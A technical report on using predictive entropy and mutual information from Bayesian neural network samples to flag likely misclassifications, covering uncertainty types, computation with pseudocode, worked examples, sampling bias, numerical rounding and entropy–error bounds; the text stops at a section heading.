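# Using predictive entropy and mutual information to flag likely misclassifications in Bayesian neural networks

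## What a Bayesian neural network is and what it means to flag an error

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training normally fixes at one value each. Drawing several sets of weights from that distribution gives several predictions for the same input. When the network is a classifier, meaning that it sorts inputs into classes, those predictions yield two common uncertainty scores. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are after averaging over the draws. Mutual information measures how much the predictions from different draws disagree. People use both scores to guess which classifications are wrong, so that they can discard them or have a person check them.

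### Class probabilities and confident mistakes

An ordinary neural classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(y=c\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, and $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the network assigns high probability to the correct class for most labelled examples. The result is a single setting of the weights, which gives one list of probabilities for each input.

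The largest probability a classifier outputs is often an unreliable estimate of the chance that its answer is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet gets wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other "stone wall" with 88%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave its top class an average probability of 91% when fed pure random noise. The average probability on a wrong answer was 86% for MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

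Softmax outputs can be overconfident partly because softmax uses exponentials, which turn a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. The more serious problem is that a single setting of the weights contains no information about the other settings that would have fitted the training data about as well. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a case where a fitted curve continues past the last training point. Far from the training data, softmax turns the height of the curve into a probability of 1, even though another curve through the same data might have bent the other way.

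### Averaging over the networks that fit the data

The Bayesian remedy is to keep all those curves and weight them by how plausible they are. It begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The term $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the training labels under a given setting of the weights, and $p(D)$ is a constant that makes the result, called the posterior, sum to one. The posterior gives more probability to settings that explain the data well and were plausible before the data were observed. A setting drawn from the posterior is called a posterior sample, and so is the prediction made with that setting.

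To classify a new input, a Bayesian network averages the class probabilities over the posterior. In practice that means averaging over some number $S$ of samples:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s)$$

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Each term in the sum is an ordinary softmax output, so it can be confidently wrong. But where the data don't determine the answer, different samples should confidently predict different classes, which makes the average less confident.

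The lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* gives a short proof that no prediction, including the best single sample's, has a smaller expected divergence from the true class probabilities than the average. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities and that the distribution over weights reflects rational beliefs. Both are strong assumptions for a large neural network with a prior chosen for convenience.

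In practice, nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, which may have millions of weights, so the samples come from approximations to it.

- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network makes a prediction and treats each thinned-out network as a posterior sample.
- Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, to the posterior and draws samples from that.
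- A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, which then serve as the samples.

*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) calls ensembles "not truly a Bayesian approach", because their members are just the weights at which training stopped, but accepts them as a rough approximation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the posterior given by slow but far more accurate sampling methods. That error carries over to any score computed from the approximation's samples.

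Even rough samples can reveal uncertainty that a single network does not show. Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and ran each version through a dropout network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, the probabilities varied so widely from run to run that a single run could have returned a confident 5. Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person to label such images. Their demonstration uses only one digit and does not show how often widely varying probabilities accompany a wrong answer.

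### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more training data would not remove it. For example, a smudged handwritten digit could equally be a 4 or a 9, however many digits the classifier was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more training data could remove it. For example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears may be unsure about an ape of a breed missing from its training photographs. A few hundred labelled photographs of that breed would probably fix the problem.

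The two kinds of uncertainty can lead to the same probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

For the smudged digit, every posterior sample should give roughly 50% to 4 and 50% to 9. For the unfamiliar ape, half the samples might give 95% to ape and the other half 95% to bear. Both averages are fifty-fifty, so predictive entropy is the same for the two images. Mutual information is near zero for the digit, where the samples agree, and high for the ape, where they disagree. It is therefore the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) points out that a single network's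 class probabilities can capture aleatoric uncertainty but ignore uncertainty about the weights, so a single network has no counterpart to mutual information.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to the philosophy of probability, where "aleatoric" was associated with stable frequencies and "epistemic" with degrees of belief. Modellers later used them to split total uncertainty into two parts. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal applied the split to deep networks for images, using roughly the definitions above.

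The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the classifier sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees a second, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible disappears. Similarly, a sharper scan might resolve the smudged digit, whose ambiguity is irreducible only if this image is all that is available. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

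A second complication matters more for catching errors. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the parameters after training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also include uncertainty about whether the chosen family of models contains a good one. Samples from one architecture provide little information about this. If every function the network can represent misclassifies an input, the samples may well agree on the wrong answer, and mutual information will then be too low to flag the error.

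### The task of flagging an error

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the task a compact form. Each prediction gets a score, and a threshold decides what happens to it. Written for an uncertainty score $u(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is:

$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\hat y(x) & \text{if } u(x)\le\tau\\ \text{withhold} & \text{if } u(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

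Here $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class, which has the largest averaged probability. (Jaeger and colleagues use a confidence score, so their inequality is reversed.) Misclassification detection means ranking predictions so that wrong ones score higher than right ones. Selective prediction uses this ranking to withhold the classifier's answer on the inputs with the highest scores.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor plus a rejector. Rejectors that use predictive entropy or mutual information belong to the type that works from the predictor's own output. This type can be added to an existing classifier, but it can be no better than the score it uses.

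A high uncertainty score suggests that a prediction may be wrong but can't establish this, even if the posterior is perfect. For example, if half of the digits smudged in a certain way are 4s, a classifier that answers 4 for all of them will be right half the time. A system that withholds all of those answers will discard as many correct predictions as wrong ones.

Flagging errors is easily confused with two related problems. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% probability are correct. Jaeger and colleagues argue that calibration and ranking are independent. A classifier that is right four times in five and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values don't help find the mistakes. Squaring every confidence value would ruin good calibration but leave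 the ranking unchanged. A threshold doesn't need calibrated scores either. One can choose it on held-out labelled examples, for instance to withhold 20% of cases or to ensure that at most 5% of the remaining answers are wrong.

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 results, the top probability averages 80% on wrong answers, so it is a poor guide to the chance of being right. But a randomly chosen right answer has a higher top probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. This figure is the AUROC, which would be 50% by chance.

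Out-of-distribution detection is the other related task. It means determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, regardless of how the classifier labels it. A classifier may correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar breed, even though the image may count as an outlier, and may mislabel a familiar ape as a bear. Detecting outliers and detecting errors must coincide only when the input belongs to none of the known classes, such as a photograph of a house number shown to the ape-and-bear classifier, because every available label is then wrong. Jaeger and colleagues complain that much research states the aim of catching a classifier's failures but tests only whether a method can detect outliers.

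A score can be good at detecting misclassifications but bad at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text. The network's top probability separated right tags from wrong ones with an AUROC of 96%, but when the same score was used to distinguish words in weblogs from words in newspapers, its AUROC was 61%. The weblogs were unusually close in style to the newspapers, which makes this a hard case for outlier detection, but neither figure can be inferred from the other.

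### Where the ideas came from

The option of refusing to answer comes from research on pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. As *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes, the result assumes complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which real problems seldom provide, and later work found that the rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Dennis Lindley proposed mutual information in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment teaches, and David MacKay connected it to neural networks in 1992. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues made it practical for classifiers in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). Earlier methods had to measure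 uncertainty over the parameters and update the posterior for every possible label. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the formula so that it needs only the entropies of predicted classes. They used it with Gaussian processes, another kind of Bayesian model, but *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that the method requires only that the model be Bayesian. They designed it for active learning, which means choosing which unlabelled examples are worth paying someone to label. A smudged digit is likely to be misclassified but useless to label, so they wanted a score that ranks it low. Mutual information therefore misses errors of this kind when it is used to flag misclassifications.

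Gal and Ghahramani's dropout method (2016) made it easy to get samples from networks already trained with dropout, and they proposed entropy as one way to summarise the spread. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline (2017) instead uses the largest class probability from a single network, with no posterior. It reached an AUROC for detecting errors of 97% on MNIST and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat. A Bayesian score that needs dozens of predictions per input is worth using only if it improves on this baseline enough to justify the extra computation.

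This report next explains how to compute the scores from the posterior samples, why one would expect them to track errors, and how to test on labelled examples whether they do. One needs the test results to set a threshold, to choose between predictive entropy, mutual information and the maximum probability score, and to choose how to sample the network, so those choices follow. The report then covers how well the scores have worked in medicine and the sciences, on changed data and on adversarial inputs, and the conditions under which one can rely on them.

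## Computing predictive entropy and mutual information

Both scores can be computed from several forward passes of a Bayesian network on the same input. Each pass uses one posterior sample of the weights, either a new random selection of dropped units or another member of the ensemble. For an input $x$ and $S$ passes, the calculation has six steps.

1. Run the network $S$ times and keep the logits from each pass.
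2. Apply the softmax to each pass separately, which gives pass $s$ its own probability $p_k^{(s)}$ for every class $k$.
3. Average the probabilities over the passes, class by class. The class with the largest average is the prediction.
4. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities. This is predictive entropy.
5. Compute the entropy of each pass's own probabilities and average the $S$ results. This is expected entropy.
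6. Subtract expected entropy from predictive entropy. The difference is mutual information.

With $K$ classes, the formulas are:

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_k^{(s)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

$$\underbrace{H(\mu)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big(p^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\;\text{mutual information}$$

The term $-\log p_k$ measures how surprising it would be if class $k$ were correct, and entropy is the average surprise. A class with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) follow these steps in *Beyond Accuracy* for dropout networks that classify pictures of clothing. They cite 50 passes as a good compromise between the quality of the estimates and computing time.

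In pseudocode, where `logsumexp` is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

```
for s in 1..S:
    z       = logits(x, theta[s])     # new dropout mask, or next member
    logp[s] = z - logsumexp(z)        # logarithm of the softmax
    p[s]    = exp(logp[s])
    h[s]    = -sum(p[s] * logp[s])    # entropy of this pass
logmu = logsumexp(logp, over s) - log(S)
mu    = exp(logmu)                    # averaged probabilities
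PE    = -sum(mu * logmu)              # predictive entropy
EE    = mean(h)                       # expected entropy
MI    = max(0, PE - EE)               # mutual information
label = argmax(mu)
```

Nearly all the computing time goes into the forward passes, so computing both scores takes little longer than computing one. The code uses log probabilities because they lose less precision to rounding, a problem that comes up at the end of this section.

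### Units and ranges

The scores are in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms. Readers need to know the unit to apply a published threshold, because one nat is about 1.44 bits and a threshold of 0.5 nats therefore equals 0.72 bits.

Predictive entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. That maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. Mutual information lies between 0 and predictive entropy. It also can't exceed $\log S$, as the second formula below shows, so the mutual information of a five-member ensemble is at most 1.609 nats, however many classes there are.

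Dividing either score by $\log K$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single classifier, this doesn't change how the inputs are ranked, so it can't improve or harm error detection. It helps when comparing classifiers with different numbers of classes, but mutual information is still at most $\log S$ before normalisation, so with five members and a thousand classes its normalised value can't exceed 0.23.

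### Three inputs worked by hand

Take a classifier with two classes and three inputs, A, B and C. On A, every pass gives the probabilities (0.60, 0.40). On B, half the passes give (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.21, 0.79). On C, every pass gives (0.95, 0.05).

| Input | Averaged probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
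| B | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.673 | 0.285 | 0.388 |
| C | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

All values are in nats. For B, the average of 0.99 and 0.21 is 0.60, so the averaged probabilities are the same as for A. Their entropy is $0.60\times0.511+0.40\times0.916=0.673$. The two kinds of pass have entropies of 0.056 and 0.514, which average 0.285. Subtracting this average from 0.673 gives a mutual information of 0.388.

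The network predicts the same class for all three inputs. As with the smudged digit and the unfamiliar ape, only mutual information distinguishes A from B. But mutual information is zero for both A and C, even though the chance of error under the network's predicted probabilities is 40% for A and 5% for C.

### Mutual information as a distance from the average

A difference between two entropies does not look much like a measure of disagreement, but a short rearrangement turns it into one. Since $\mu_k$ is the average of the $p_k^{(s)}$, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is itself an average over passes:

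$$H(\mu)=-\sum_k\mu_k\log\mu_k=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_k^{(s)}\log\mu_k$$

Subtracting the expected entropy leaves:

$$\text{mutual information}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_k^{(s)}\log\frac{p_k^{(s)}}{\mu_k}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}\,\|\,\mu\big)$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the average distance from each pass's prediction to the mean prediction, and it is zero only when all passes agree exactly. On B, the passes that give (0.99, 0.01) are 0.459 nats from the mean and the others are 0.317 nats from it, for an average of 0.388, as before.

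The limit of $\log S$ follows from the same formula. Each pass has weight $1/S$ in the mean, so $\mu_k$ is at least $p_k^{(s)}/S$, and no logarithm in the sum exceeds $\log S$.

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives this KL form as equivalent to the usual split and places it in a family of related measures. Another measure in the family compares each pass with every other pass instead of with the mean. On B it equals 1.154 nats, but it becomes infinite if one pass gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability in another pass. Within this family, only comparison with the mean guarantees a finite result.

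Reversing the order of the two sums splits mutual information by class. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that this split is exact:

$$\text{mutual information}=\sum_k M_k,\qquad M_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_k^{(s)}\log\frac{p_k^{(s)}}{\mu_k}$$

On B, the more probable class contributes 0.138 nats and the less probable one 0.250. This breakdown is useful when errors involving one class are more serious than others, as with severe eye disease in Toure and Stephens's main experiment.

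### An approximation from variances

Mutual information is related to a more familiar quantity, the variance of the class probabilities across passes. (Ruijs and colleagues, for example, also report the standard deviation across passes as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.) Toure and Stephens derive the relationship by expanding the entropy around the mean prediction.

The function $-p\log p$ has first derivative $-1-\log p$ and second derivative $-1/p$. Entropy is a sum of such terms, one per class, so there are no second-order terms that mix two classes. For a pass whose prediction is close to the mean,

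$$H\big(p^{(s)}\big)\approx H(\mu)-\sum_k(1+\log\mu_k)\big(p_k^{(s)}-\mu_k\big)-\frac12\sum_k\frac{\big(p_k^{(s)}-\mu_k\big)^2}{\mu_k}$$

Now average over the passes. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The squared deviations average to the variance. What remains is expected entropy on the left, and on the right predictive entropy minus a sum of variances. Hence:

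$$\text{mutual information}\approx\frac12\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\mu_k}$$

Because of the division by $\mu_k$, the same amount of variation contributes more when a class has a small mean probability. If a class's probability typically moves by 0.01 between passes, it adds 0.005 nats when its mean is 0.01 but only 0.0001 nats when its mean is 0.5.

The approximation is very accurate when the passes disagree only mildly. If half the passes give (0.65, 0.35) and half give (0.55, 0.45), the exact formula and the approximation both give 0.0052 nats. On B, where the passes disagree strongly, the variance is $0.39^2=0.152$ and the approximation gives 0.317 nats, 18% below the true value of 0.388.

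It does much worse when most passes give a class almost no probability and a few give it a lot. Suppose nine passes in ten rule a class out entirely and the tenth gives it 0.5. The exact mutual information is 0.129 nats, but the approximation gives 0.237. The next term in the expansion shows why:

$$\text{mutual information}\approx\frac12\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\mu_k}-\frac16\sum_k\frac{m_{3,k}}{\mu_k^2}$$

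Here $m_{3,k}$ is the average cubed deviation, which is positive when a class has many low values and occasional high ones. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so a rare class tends to have this shape, and dividing by $\mu_k^2$ magnifies the effect. Adding the new term doesn't fix the estimate. In the example, it lowers the estimate from 0.237 to −0.361, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative.

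Toure and Stephens therefore use the cubic term only as a warning. For each class they compute its size relative to the variance term,

$$\rho_k=\frac{|m_{3,k}|}{3\,\mu_k\,\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}$$

and distrust the approximation when $\rho_k$ exceeds 0.3, a cut-off that they describe as a practical tolerance and not a constant of nature. In the nine-in-ten example, $\rho_k$ is 2.7 for the rare class, so the warning works. On B it is zero, because the two kinds of pass lie symmetrically around the mean, yet the approximation is still 18% off. A low $\rho_k$ rules out trouble from skewness but not from sheer size of disagreement.

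In Toure and Stephens's main test, on 7,948 photographs of retinas, the approximation ranked the images in almost the same order as exact mutual information. The rank correlation between the two was 0.998 and the ordinary correlation was 0.988. The skewness check passed for more than 94% of images in the two milder grades of disease, but for only 63% in the rarest and most severe grade.

The absolute values were less reliable. Averaged over a test set, the approximation was 1.00 to 1.02 times the exact value for small Bayesian networks trained from scratch. For Monte Carlo dropout added to a pretrained network, it was 1.62 times the exact value on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1.89 times on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Some inflation is inherent when there are many classes, because the approximation can reach $(K-1)/2$, which for ten classes is 4.5 nats, nearly twice the largest possible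 predictive entropy. The approximation is useful for explanation, but there is little reason to threshold on it, since the exact formula needs no extra forward passes.

### The effect of too few passes

One thing it explains is why a handful of passes makes mutual information look smaller than it is. The variance in the derivation is the average squared deviation of the $S$ predictions from their own mean. That mean always lies at least as close to them, in squared distance, as the mean over the whole posterior does. With independent passes, the average squared deviation is too small by a factor of exactly $1-1/S$ on average. Ignoring the smaller effect of errors in $\mu_k$, mutual information inherits the same factor:

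$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{estimate from } S \text{ passes}\big]\approx\Big(1-\frac1S\Big)\times\text{value with unlimited passes}$$

The shortfall is about 20% with five passes, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty. Multiplying the estimate by $S/(S-1)$ roughly removes it. The variances that Toure and Stephens use already include this correction because they divide by $S-1$ instead of $S$.

We can check the rule exactly on input B. Suppose each pass is equally likely to give (0.99, 0.01) or (0.21, 0.79). With two passes, the predictions match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.388. The average estimate is 0.194, exactly half the true value. With five passes, the average over all possible splits is 0.318, and the rule predicts 0.310.

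The bias comes entirely from the estimate of predictive entropy, which is too low on average by roughly the mutual information divided by $S$. The estimate of expected entropy is an average over independent passes, so it is unbiased for any $S$. The bias is negligible for an input like A and largest for inputs where the passes disagree most.

Because the factor is about the same for every input, it hardly affects the ranking of inputs by mutual information. It does matter when someone sets a threshold with fifty passes and then runs five to save time, or compares the raw scores of a five-member ensemble with those of a fifty-pass dropout network. Random variation in the sampled predictions affects the ranking more. With five passes on B, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five give the same prediction. The estimated mutual information is then zero, and B looks like an input on which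 the samples agree. With ten passes, the chance is one in 512.

### Averaging the wrong thing

A common mistake is to average the logits and apply the softmax once, instead of applying the softmax to each pass and averaging the probabilities. Averaging the logits produces the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, which gives extra weight to very confident passes.

On B, the gap between the two logits is 4.60 in half the passes and −1.32 in the other half. Averaging the logits before the softmax gives a mean gap of 1.64 and probabilities of (0.837, 0.163), whereas averaging the probabilities gives (0.60, 0.40). This mistake lowers predictive entropy from 0.673 to 0.445 nats and mutual information from 0.388 to 0.160 nats, and it hides disagreement on the inputs where the passes disagree most.

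Averaging logits instead of probabilities can even make the mutual information negative. If one pass gives (0.50, 0.50) and another has a logit gap of 10, the correct mutual information is 0.216 nats, but averaging the logits first gives −0.307. A program that returns clearly negative values is probably averaging logits. The predicted class can also change. If one pass gives a class 0.9999 and three give it 0.30, the average probability is 0.475, but averaging the logits gives 0.84. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately average logits over dropout passes, but they use them for a different score, the largest logit, which doesn't require probabilities.

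Another mistake is to take the entropy of a single pass. For B, one pass gives either 0.056 or 0.514 nats at random, never the correct 0.673. Over many passes these values average to the expected entropy, so a single pass leaves out the disagreement between passes and adds random noise. The entropy of an ordinary network with dropout switched off doesn't have this noise and is a legitimate score, but it comes from one setting of the weights. Jaeger and colleagues list it separately from the entropy of averaged dropout predictions. Many papers call both "predictive entropy", so readers need to check which one a reported result refers to.

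### Calling predictive entropy aleatoric

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, expected entropy is the usual estimate of the aleatoric part, and mutual information measures the epistemic part. Ruijs and colleagues label all three quantities this way. An appendix to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) also uses mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian networks, but it names predictive entropy as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For deep ensembles, the same appendix uses "predictive entropy" for the average of the members' entropies, which is expected entropy, and "predictive variance" for mutual information.

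Under the labels for Bayesian networks, input B has 0.673 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.388 nats of epistemic uncertainty. Their sum, 1.061 nats, exceeds the maximum of 0.693 for two classes because it counts the disagreement between passes twice. The labels also make B look as noisy as A, although B's expected entropy is less than half of A's.

Predictive entropy can consistently be called aleatoric, but only if another measure replaces mutual information as the epistemic part. Schweighofer and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty of whichever model makes the prediction. If the averaged probabilities make the prediction, their entropy is aleatoric by definition. The epistemic part is then the distance from those probabilities to the true ones. Averaging that distance over the posterior samples gives 0.766 nats on B, whereas the mutual information is 0.388.

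Expected entropy is only an estimate of the entropy of the true class probabilities. As Schweighofer and colleagues note, it can be higher or lower than the true value, and it depends heavily on the posterior. If all the posterior samples are overconfident, it will be too low, however noisy the data are.

### Rounding in the softmax

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. In a two-class problem, this happens once the gap between the logits passes about 8 with 16-bit numbers, 17 with 32-bit numbers and 37 with 64-bit numbers. All inputs beyond that gap get a top probability of 1, so the maximum probability score can no longer rank them.

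Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the top probability became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Going back to the standard 32 bits did not fully solve it. The table gives the rate of rounding errors and the AUROC for detecting misclassifications with the top probability, both in percent, at 16, 32 and 64 bits. BREEDS is a set of everyday photographs drawn from the ImageNet collection, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

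| Network and data | Rounding errors (16 / 32 / 64 bits) | AUROC (16 / 32 / 64 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 / 81.8 / 1.9 | 69.3 / 85.9 / 94.9 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 80.2 / 52.6 / 0.4 | 72.7 / 88.9 / 94.4 |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 69.0 / 47.2 / 0.3 | 68.8 / 83.6 / 88.1 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 68.7 / 30.3 / 0.0 | 79.3 / 90.1 / 90.3 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 41.5 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 92.0 / 93.7 / 93.7 |
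| Convolutional network, SVHN | 41.8 / 17.3 / 0.0 | 89.6 / 92.8 / 92.9 |

Vision transformers, a newer and more confident type of network, lose the most at 32 bits. On CIFAR-10, where the transformer is right 98.8% of the time, moving from 32 to 64 bits raises the AUROC by nine points without changing the network. For the smaller convolutional networks, 32 bits are nearly as good as 64. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them all by a constant so that fewer probabilities round to 1. Comparing an entropy score with the top probability in 32 bits may put the top probability at an unfair disadvantage.

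Jaeger and colleagues tested rounding only for the top probability, but the arithmetic suggests that rounding affects entropy far less if the program computes it from log-probabilities. Floating-point numbers are coarse near 1 and extremely fine near 0. When the top probability rounds to 1, its own term in the entropy becomes zero, but the small probabilities of the other classes remain nonzero and supply most of the entropy. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the 32-bit entropy is about $4.1\times10^{-8}$ nats, some 5% below the true value. With a gap of 25 it is about a hundred times smaller, so entropy still ranks the two inputs correctly even though both have a computed top probability of exactly 1. This works up to a gap of about 87 in 32 bits but only about 17 in 16 bits, because the small probabilities themselves then round to zero. The maximum probability score can avoid the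 rounding problem to the same extent if the program adds up the probabilities of all the other classes instead of subtracting the largest from 1.

Mutual information is also prone to rounding error, because it is the difference between two entropies that are nearly equal whenever the passes agree. For an input like A, both entropies are close to 0.67, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. A true value of zero can then come out slightly negative, so the pseudocode replaces negative results with zero. Toure and Stephens report average values from 0.0045 to 0.238 nats, far above this level, so rounding can only change the order of inputs on which the passes agree almost perfectly.

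## Why uncertain predictions are wrong more often

The link between uncertainty and error is simplest when the averaged probabilities are correct. That means that among all inputs to which the network assigns (0.60, 0.40), 60% really belong to the first class. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, so it is wrong whenever the true class is a different one. Its chance of error on input $x$ is therefore

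$$\varepsilon(x)=1-\max_k\mu_k$$

This is the maximum probability score. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) gives the same expression for the lowest error rate any guessing method can reach. If the probabilities are correct, no other score can rank inputs better by their chance of error. In that case, predictive entropy detects errors only as well as it reproduces this ranking.

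### How closely entropy follows the chance of error

Predictive entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\mu)=h(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,H(r),\qquad h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

The first part, $h(\varepsilon)$, is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. In the second part, $r$ is the list of probabilities of the other $K-1$ classes, rescaled to sum to one. $H(r)$ is zero if a single class holds all the remaining probability, and reaches its maximum of $\log(K-1)$ if the other classes are equally probable. Putting in the maximum gives Fano's inequality:

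$$H(\mu)\le h(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\log(K-1)$$

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) expresses the right-hand side of Fano's inequality as the exact maximum entropy for a given chance of error $\varepsilon$, so no tighter limit holds for every distribution with that chance of error. This maximum grows with $\varepsilon$, so a high entropy guarantees that the chance of error is above some minimum.

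A limit in the other direction says that the chance of error is at most half the entropy, measured in bits:

$$\varepsilon\le\tfrac12 H(\mu)$$

The proof has two cases. If $\varepsilon$ is at most one half, the entropy is at least $h(\varepsilon)$. In bits, $h(\varepsilon)$ is concave and equals $2\varepsilon$ at 0 and at one half, so it lies above $2\varepsilon$ in between. If $\varepsilon$ is more than one half, no class has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, so the entropy is at least $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is larger than $2\varepsilon$. Sason and Verdú credit the result to several groups working independently. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, say that Kovalevskij may have been the first to derive an upper bound of this kind, in 1965.

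The table applies these limits to a classifier with ten classes. The second and third columns give the lowest and highest possible chance of error for a single input with the stated entropy. The chance is lowest when the other nine classes are equally probable and highest when as few classes as possible share the probability.

| Predictive entropy (nats) | Lowest chance of error | Highest chance of error | Half the entropy in bits |
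|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 20% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 57% | 72% |
| 2.0 | 60% | 86% | over 100% |

An input at 0.1 nats is certain to be less likely to be misclassified than one at 0.5, and the same holds for each step down the table. When two inputs have similar entropies, either may be more likely to be misclassified, because each entropy allows a wide range of error rates. At 1 nat, for example, one prediction may be wrong 22% of the time and another 57%.

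Half the entropy in bits is a loose upper limit on the chance of error for a single input, but it can be exact when averaged over a batch. Suppose the network is split fifty-fifty between two classes on 72% of the inputs and certain about the rest. The average entropy is then 0.72 bits (0.5 nats), and the error rate is 36%.

### Two classes and five classes

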